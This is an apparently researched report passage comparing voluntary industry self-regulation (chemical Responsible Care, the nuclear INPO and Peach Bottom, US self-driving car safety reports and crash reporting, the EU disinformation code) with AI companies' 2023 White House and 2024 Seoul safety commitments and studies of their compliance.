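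The raw figures make the programme look effective. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by the same economists, reports that members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and size, fell by 11.8% a year in the 1990s, against 2.6% for non-members. But members had started out dirtier, and dirty plants usually have cheaper improvements left to make. Members did not improve faster than equally dirty plants outside the programme, which is the comparison that matters. Only some of the draft's statistical models linked membership to higher pollution, so the evidence that the programme brought no benefit is stronger than the evidence for the 15.9% increase.

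King and Lenox offer a reason why joining might make a firm pollute more. Outsiders could not tell which members had done the work, so a dirty firm could expect joining to reduce pressure from campaigners and regulators. On this account, many of the free riders were inside the programme, benefiting from a reputation that more careful members had earned.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

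That figure needs more caution than the pollution result. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The 69% reduction depends on the model's estimate that members would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The sample contained only 304 accidents, the result is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. When the economists matched members with non-members that looked similar in the data, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents in those years, but the number could easily be a fraction of the headline figure.

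Both studies can be right because preventing accidents and reducing pollution affect a company's finances differently. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, point out that a firm with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and legal claims. Much of the improvement comes from closer attention by managers, which costs little, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Cutting emissions often means redesigning a process or installing new equipment, and the law did not limit many of the chemicals in the inventory, so a firm could spend heavily without saving anything. The association enforced its safety codes no more strictly than its pollution code, so the codes seem to have worked where they reminded executives of something already in the firm's interest.

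### Outside auditors from 2005

The industry responded to its critics by bringing in auditors. When the research attracted press attention in 2002, an industry representative said the association had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system", the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association also voted that year to require certification by an independent auditor, starting in 2005. Every member had to pass its first audit by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

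*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. It compared members with other chemical plants before and after certification was introduced, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li and colleagues made the same comparison for accidents at 1,460 facilities and also found no significant effect. Over 1995–2010 as a whole, they found that members had no significant safety advantage. Either the early benefit had faded or other firms had caught up.

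One likely explanation is that the auditors were checking companies' management systems. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft of the emissions study, explains that a company had to show it had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress. The standard required no particular level of emissions, so an honest auditor could certify a plant whose pollution had not fallen.

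By the time the auditors arrived, the law also required all companies to do most of what the auditors might have enforced. Government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. This is hardening on a large scale, but regulators did not necessarily copy the codes, since Bhopal had alarmed governments as well as companies.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

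In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended that the nuclear industry "set and police its own standards of excellence", in addition to following strict government rules. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, two months after the commission reported. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, and the industry hoped to match the navy's safety record, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

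Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO and helps fund it. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest were staff from other companies' plants who joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched people operate and maintain the plant and tested operators in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they would teach plant staff to tick boxes.

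INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and showed them the grades for every site. About 40% of sites received a 1. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. One executive said this drew the attention of the industry's most senior people to whichever plant was doing badly. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

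Good grades also lowered a utility's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities jointly own and that covers damage to the plants themselves. The insurer required each utility either to be an active member of INPO or to prove that it had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option. The insurance contracts therefore made INPO membership binding in practice, although no statute required it.

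INPO could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut down a reactor. It met the NRC four times a year and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox report that by 2000 INPO had shown the NRC its assessment of a plant only twice, and that in one of those cases the NRC made its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

### Peach Bottom

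Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, in Pennsylvania, resisted nearly all of these pressures for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a January 1988 letter to the utility's board. The utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors told the chief executive that the plant's performance was declining. A year later they gave it a grade of 5. The NRC fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a string of operators' errors, and that autumn INPO raised the grade to 4. The reactors kept running, although the insurer had been entitled to INPO's reports since 1984.

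Six General Electric engineers, hired by the company as contractors to make its operators more professional, complained to managers without success. They then told the NRC that operators were sleeping on shift, and on 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Witnesses later told the company's investigators that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands in the control room, and that on one occasion everyone in it had been asleep.

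The company blamed the operators, but INPO blamed the executives and gave the plant another rating of 5 when it inspected again that September. At the meeting to discuss the results, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was raising these problems when the company had just reorganised. Pate wrote to the board that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that no one at headquarters appeared to have been held to account. Pate also asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, less than a month after Pate's letter, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019).

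The episode earned INPO a reputation for toughness, but it also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO's inspectors had correctly diagnosed the trouble in 1984, and two terrible grades had not fixed it. The reactors stopped because contractors went to a regulator with the power to stop them. INPO's letter mattered afterwards, when the idle plant was costing money and the directors had a reason to listen. The NRC added to the pressure with its own investigation, and in 1988 its staff proposed penalties for both the company and the operators (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*).

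### Better performance, with nobody to compare

American nuclear plants have improved much since 1979. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) gives figures of 63 and 92 for the change over INPO's lifetime. The 92 matches the median plant's output in 2014 as a percentage of what it could have produced. When the oil spill commission reported, no site had received a 5, INPO's worst rating, since the late 1980s. The political scientist Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats the transformation as a surprising success for self-regulation.

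Nobody knows how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined and there are no non-members for comparison. Over the same years, utilities gained experience and the NRC regulated them. Owners also had their own financial reason to improve reliability, since a plant earns more money when it runs for more of the year. Even Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in an interview with Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

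High output doesn't show that a plant is safe, either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had made a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. NRC officials had delayed ordering an inspection, partly to spare the plant's finances, according to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. The plant came close to a serious accident even though both systems of oversight covered it.

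### Why INPO had more power over its members

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | About 10% of chemical firms, with a third of facilities | Every American nuclear utility |
| Who checked | The firm itself, with some peer review from 1996 | Permanent inspectors and staff from other utilities |
| What they checked | Whether the firm had adopted the practices | How people ran the plant |
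| Who learned of a bad result | The trade association | Rival chief executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the regulator |
| What it could cost | Embarrassment, or expulsion in theory | Higher premiums, a chief executive's standing or a shutdown |

With only two programmes and this many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Some clearly did little on their own. Responsible Care added outside auditors in 2005 without any measurable result, and Peach Bottom had thorough inspections for years before its managers acted on the findings.

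Both industries believed that one company's disaster would hurt them all, but nuclear companies had much more reason to believe it. Utilities had ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978 and cancelled 97, and a second accident might have closed the ones they had built. The blogger Devanney points out that federal accident liability law also made plant owners, in effect, each other's insurers. A chemical company could survive another firm's accident, and a diversified one might barely be affected. King and Lenox add that the chemical association was protecting the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion without cutting its members' emissions. It was also a lobby group, whereas INPO does not campaign for the industry.

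Utilities could be open with each other because most served their own regions and competed little. Ellis says they also used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. That is becoming less true. Place told Gallier that some developers of new reactors are guarding their designs, that INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so it can talk to them, and that INPO has had little contact with others. A start-up with investors to satisfy may also care less about what happens to a forty-year-old plant in another state.

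INPO also had the advantage of being backed by the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted by King and Lenox). The oil spill commission gives two examples of what can happen without such a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities avoided federal rules on toxic coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan, and also in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released over a billion gallons of the ash.

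INPO's inspections depend on secrecy. INPO shows its assessments to utility executives and site managers, lets the insurer read the grades but not keep copies, and removes the plant's name before sharing a lesson with the rest of the industry. Staff can admit mistakes without seeing them reported in the press, and a chief executive can accept help from a rival without alarming shareholders. Inspectors learn far more when people talk to them freely. Even with this secrecy, Philadelphia Electric at first refused to let INPO see the evidence from its own investigation.

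In exchange for this candour, the public has to trust INPO, because outsiders cannot check whether its grades are fair or whether it goes to the regulator soon enough. This is easier to defend in nuclear power than it would be elsewhere, because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its own findings. But when INPO told Philadelphia Electric in January 1986 that Peach Bottom had received the lowest possible grade, nobody told the people who lived nearby.

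## Technology firms: self-driving car safety reports and the EU disinformation code

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, invited developers of self-driving cars to publish accounts of how they kept people safe. It left readers to judge those accounts, whereas INPO grades nuclear plants and keeps the grades from the public.

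### Twelve topics and no review

NHTSA made this invitation in *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, its guidance on cars designed to do all the driving themselves, at least in some places and conditions. The guidance did not cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road.

Each developer could publish a "Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment" on 12 topics. These included how the car detects objects and responds to them, the conditions in which it can operate, how it reaches a safe state when something fails, how the developer tests it, and how well it resists hackers. The company's crash record was not one of the 12 topics. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* suggested "summary information" for companies to provide. NHTSA set no standard for a car to meet, and it neither approved nor evaluated the reports. Compliance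 cannot be calculated because publishing a report did not commit a developer to anything specific.

Reviewers usually judged participation against the number of companies with permits to test self-driving cars in California:

| Source of the count | Self-assessments published | California permit holders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Watchdog, soon after the programme began | 3 | 55 | 5% |
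| NTSB, 2019 | 16 | 62 | 26% |
| FreightWaves, 2020 | 23 | 66 | 35% |

The ratio only roughly measures participation, because some developers tested in other states. The number of reports kept growing. In August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index linked to 26 reports and named nine more companies whose links no longer worked. The index did not list Tesla, but it is an incomplete record, because it also omitted Bosch and BMW, which had both published reports.

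The reports varied greatly in quality. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, compared the first three to "slick marketing brochures". Two years later, Becic, an accident investigator, said that some reports were "quite detailed and technical" while others were marketing brochures (FreightWaves, *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*).

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone and looked up only about one second before the impact.

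The investigators put much of the blame on how Uber ran its tests. Its self-driving division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The company had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator involved in the crash, even afterward.

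Uber had not published a self-assessment when the crash happened. It published one that November, nearly eight months later, and in early 2019 NHTSA praised Uber and 11 other companies for their "commitment to prioritizing safety". The crash is therefore evidence of poor participation in the programme, not of a company hiding problems in its report. An earlier report might not have exposed the danger anyway, because the guidance only encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor whether operators were paying attention.

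The NTSB said the reports were uneven because companies did not have to submit them, the guidance was cursory, and nobody assessed what came in. In November 2019 it recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing a self-driving car on public roads and check whether each plan included adequate safeguards.

NHTSA (2020) refused, replying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information and that the voluntary approach was "the best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more consensus.

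NHTSA had a point about the technology, since nobody had an accepted measure of how well a car perceives the road, and the NTSB admitted that one would be hard to develop. But any competent inspector could have found most of Uber's failings without such a measure, by asking whether the company had a safety manager or watched its own videos. The NTSB has not changed its position. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* describes the self-assessments as having "a very limited benefit" and does not mark either recommendation as closed.

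### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021, 15 months after its refusal, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes. It used its existing power, under the main federal law on vehicle safety, to demand information from any company, and left the self-assessments voluntary. FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* reported that the order covered 108 companies. They had to report certain crashes in which an automated system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order applied to driver assistance as well as self-driving cars.

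NHTSA had known little about such crashes. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains that the agency's older rules required a manufacturer to report a death only if someone had alleged that the vehicle was defective. Those reports arrived quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had automated systems. According to Fortune (2021), NHTSA had sent investigators to 31 crashes involving driver assistance in the six years before the order, and 25 of them involved Autopilot.

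In the first ten months of reporting under the order, through the middle of May 2022, NHTSA received reports of 130 crashes involving self-driving systems and 392 involving driver assistance. One of the self-driving crashes, which involved a prototype, led to a recall. Teslas accounted for 273 of the driver assistance crashes, or 70%, according to IoT World Today's *Teslas Using Autopilot Involved in 273 Crashes Since July* (2022).

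Tesla's share does not show that its system was more dangerous than others. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these figures. Some manufacturers also receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data.

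NHTSA can fairly be criticised for inviting companies to describe their approach to safety for nearly four years before requiring them to report crashes. It would be less fair to say that the self-assessments had concealed all these crashes, because NHTSA had never asked for crash counts in them, and most of the crashes involved driver assistance, which the voluntary programme did not cover.

### What Cruise left out

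Compulsory reports can omit bad news too, as the self-driving company Cruise showed. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The next day Cruise sent NHTSA the required report, which was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash. Neither that report nor a second one, due ten days after the crash, mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a written report on 3 November.

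Cruise staff tried to show NHTSA the video in a call on the morning after the crash, but the part with the dragging failed to play, and they did not mention the dragging in their spoken summary. They gave NHTSA a copy of the video later that day. Cruise still accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

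In September 2024 Cruise had also agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that the company reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. For two years Cruise had to tell NHTSA every 90 days about its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations and the specific safety metrics it used to decide whether to expand or cut back its operations. This was much closer to a useful safety report than anything the 12 topics had called for, and NHTSA got it from one company as part of a settlement.

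### The position in 2026

The crash-reporting order is still in force, though NHTSA has relaxed it. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a minor collision in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car and the damage is likely to be under $1,000. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) keeps the reporting duty in place for three years and allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

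In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years. It estimated that companies would spend 19,208 hours a year on them, down from 31,319 under the previous version. It defended the five-day deadline by saying that its staff often took several days to follow up anyway, and that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly serious crash. Consumer Reports, a product-testing and consumer group, welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version exempted some crashes and did little about companies that under-report.

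Crash reporting has become mandatory in the United States, but the self-assessments in which developers are expected to explain their safety plans are still voluntary.

### Whether companies leave out what looks bad

Companies that write their own safety reports have a reason to leave out anything that makes them look careless, especially if nobody will check. The brochures and Cruise's conduct both fit this explanation. But some companies have volunteered unflattering facts. Waymo published data on 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019 and 2020, including 18 crashes and 29 near misses, according to techyes' *Nhtsa autonomous vehicle crash report data*. Waymo may have had a good record, in which case its openness is weak evidence of what a company with a bad record would do.

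The self-assessments also generally became fuller over time, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress*, which called BMW's one of the most thorough. Uber added information to its own in August 2020, according to Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, but it did so after federal investigators had publicly criticised the company over a death.

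Pennsylvania provides the best evidence against a simple contrast between voluntary and compulsory reporting. In July 2018, influenced by the Tempe crash, the state's transport department began offering permits to companies testing self-driving cars. Companies did not need a permit to test, but all six developers testing in the state applied. Officials asked each of them for more documents or a clearer explanation before granting a permit. Two had included their NHTSA self-assessments in their applications. The department told the NTSB that companies wanted the permit because it served as the state's stamp of approval.

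Pennsylvania got full participation and better information without making companies take part. Only six companies were involved, and they applied soon after a death that had shaken the industry, so the result might not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that a company's own report becomes much more useful when someone who knows the subject can send it back with questions, which no one could do under NHTSA's voluntary programme.

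Requiring a report can give companies a new reason to distort it. California requires companies to report each year how often their self-driving systems disengage, meaning that the system hands control back to the operator or the operator takes over. Critics cited by the NTSB point out that a developer could improve its figures by making the system slower to give up control, which might make the tests more dangerous.

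### The EU's disinformation code

The European Commission asked online platforms to make commitments as well as describe their practices. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, along with several advertising trade associations. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The signatories promised to cut off advertising revenue to sites that spread disinformation, make political adverts identifiable, act against fake accounts, help users find reliable information and support researchers.

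An advisory panel of media organisations, fact-checkers, academics and civil society groups read the EU disinformation code before anyone signed it. The panel objected that it had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement, and so did not deserve to be called a code of practice.

The Commission's own assessment in September 2020 gave the code some credit for opening the platforms' policies to public scrutiny. But it found that companies applied the code inconsistently across platforms and countries and had no common definitions of important terms. There were no agreed indicators for measuring progress, so the Commission could not tell how well the code was working, despite having many figures. Outsiders could not get the data they needed to check what the platforms reported.

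A much more detailed version followed in June 2022, with 34 signatories and 44 commitments divided into 128 specific measures. Signatories had to describe what they had done under each measure they accepted and, for many measures, provide figures, often by country. The largest platforms were to report every six months. The new version dealt with several of the faults the Commission had found, but each signatory could still choose which commitments applied to its services and later change its selection.

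### Leaving before the law arrives

The Commission always intended the new code to work alongside the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections and public debate, but it does not ban disinformation. These platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. If the Commission recognises a voluntary code under the DSA, auditors must also check whether these platforms are keeping the commitments they signed.

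Twitter left the code in May 2023, three months before the DSA's duties began to apply to it. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, pointed out that the legal obligations would apply regardless. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous October and cut most of its staff. In February the Commission had criticised Twitter's first report under the new code for lacking data and any information about work with fact-checkers.

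The other large platforms stayed but promised less. In January 2025, the signatories submitted new lists of the commitments they accepted, in preparation for the code's recognition under the DSA. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin research group, counted nearly a third fewer measures on the largest platforms' lists than in 2022. Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from all the fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new status, because it did not consider adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos appropriate or effective. The Commission endorsed the code in February, and it took effect as a code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025.

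Google had never used fact-checking to decide how to rank or remove content and had no plans to start, so dropping the promise changed its obligations more than its products. It also showed that the promise had little effect while nobody could enforce it.

### Whether the approaching law caused the retreat

In its letter, Google linked its withdrawal to the code's new status, which is the clearest evidence that platforms withdrew because their commitments were about to gain legal force. The other evidence is more mixed. Twitter was abandoning many of its earlier policies under a new owner and might have left anyway. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, where no such code was about to gain legal force. American politics had turned against content moderation, and this probably influenced what companies were willing to promise in Europe as well.

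Some of the dropped promises had also become redundant. A separate EU regulation on political advertising was due to apply from October 2025, and Google had already announced that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before then, so it would no longer need to promise to label them. About two-thirds of the measures survived, even though the platforms knew that auditors would soon check them. It is fair to conclude that the approaching law made some companies retreat, but not that it accounts for the whole decline.

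The DNA manufacturers that asked Congress to make screening compulsory are also evidence against a general rule that companies withdraw from voluntary promises that are about to become binding. But a screening law would bind their competitors too, whereas recognition under the DSA gave the disinformation code more weight only for companies that had signed it, and only for the commitments they had accepted. A platform could therefore reduce its exposure by promising less. Companies could not limit their obligations this way under NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

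### Audits and enforcement since July 2025

Recognition under the DSA only partly hardened the code. Membership is still voluntary, and breaking a commitment is not in itself a breach of the law. Following the code can help a platform show that it is reducing risks as the DSA requires, and the Commission may hold a refusal to take part against a platform that gives no good explanation. The largest signatories must now have their commitments audited every year, but auditors check only the commitments a platform has signed, so they cannot fault it for those it dropped in January 2025. It is also too early to tell whether the audits change what platforms do.

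The most prominent penalty went to X, formerly Twitter, which had left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the DSA, having found that its blue ticks misled users about which accounts were verified, that its public library of adverts was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers' access to data. The fine was for breaking the law, not the code, but Twitter's promises in 2018 had included transparent advertising and support for researchers. On the same day the Commission accepted legally binding commitments from TikTok to improve its own library of adverts. TikTok had been under investigation and could have been fined if it had refused. The EU has also used a voluntary code linked to a binding law for general-purpose AI.

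## What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024, and what they did

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight promises about AI to the White House. The promises had to be voluntary because Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most capable models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made a second set, this time with a deadline.

### The promises to the White House

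The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces the July 2023 text, in which the companies undertook to:

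1. Test models for dangerous abilities and other flaws before major releases, using both their own staff and outside experts. Developers call this red-teaming.
2. Share information about risks with each other and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
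5. Develop watermarks or other ways for people to tell that sound or images came from AI.
6. Publish reports on significant new models, covering their abilities, their limits and the results of safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are quite specific. Under the third, a company must limit access to model weights to staff who need it for their jobs, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Others are too vague for anyone to break. The companies agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children" without defining either or setting dates. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called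 for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The promises were also narrow in scope. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier, so they covered no model on sale that day. If the frontier moves as the industry advances, a company whose models never surpass it could keep releasing new ones without having promised to test them. The September version sensibly fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own most advanced one.

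The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called the promises a "bridge to government action". Floridi counts an explicit link to a coming law as one sign that such promises are a step towards binding rules, but he also wants a timetable, and there was none. The promises outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, and President Trump's White House obtained new ones in September 2026.

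### What the 16 signatories could show

The main evidence on compliance comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. For evidence, they used only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

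The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The three-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic amounts to one indicator, and means little because the scorers at first disagreed on a quarter of the total.

| Promise | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar markers | 92% |
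| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The score at the top of the table overstates the industry's performance, because half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images and generally passed the watermarking indicators by default. The eight that did averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise. The bottom row has two figures because Wang and colleagues treat Palantir inconsistently. They give 17% in their summary, where they count Palantir as having shown nothing on the security of weights, and 23% in their detailed results, where they count it as having shown everything. On the lower count, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

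Some points took little effort to earn. All 16 companies passed the indicator for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. Every company reported what its models could do, as companies also do in their advertising. None could show that it had helped citizens understand the technology.

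### Disclosure and conduct

The 53% figure is not the share of promises the companies kept, because only the sixth promise obliged them to publish evidence. For the others, a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies have the strongest reason to withhold details about the security of weights, since a detailed description might help a thief. But at least one company earned each of the three indicators for that promise, so others could probably disclose more than they do.

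The score can also overstate compliance, because a company can publish a good description of a practice that barely exists, and nobody inspected the practices. Wang and colleagues did reject some claims. Meta said that it had met the promise to share information by releasing material about its models, but they gave it no credit because they thought the promise meant sharing more than was already public. They also gave Salesforce no credit for its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws, because it had not said that the programme covered AI. But they could assess only documents, so actual compliance could be higher or lower than 53%. That figure measures how much of what the companies promised they had publicly accounted for, and 15 of them had had over a year to do so.

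The six highest scores belong to the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Early signatories also did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September.

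These findings overlap almost entirely because all six members of the forum were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the forum and scored 37%, slightly below the average for non-members. One company is not enough to be sure, but signing early does not seem to raise a score by itself.

It is harder to tell whether joining the forum improves compliance. The forum publishes technical guidance that might help its members comply. But the White House wrote the promises mainly for developers like these members, which had models to test and weights to protect. A company that mostly builds products on other firms' models has less to report, so members might score higher even without the forum's help. Scores for Amazon and Meta from before they joined in May 2024 would help separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues scored each company only once.

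The study cannot measure the effect of the promises, because it has no scores from before the signing and none for companies that declined to sign. Its automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began months before the signing could earn a point, much as cuts made before 33/50 began counted towards its goal. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did differently because of it, which the White House had not asked them to do.

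### The Seoul promises and their deadline

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

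In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. The company had to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them, and explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them.

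That is a much stronger promise than any of the eight from 2023, and a published document with a due date is easy to check. But the companies kept most of the judgement for themselves. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with its government's input only "as appropriate", and decides whether its model has reached one. It may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, and it may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains what changed and why.

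There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep promises made at summits. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access by late April 2024. The British technology ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough.

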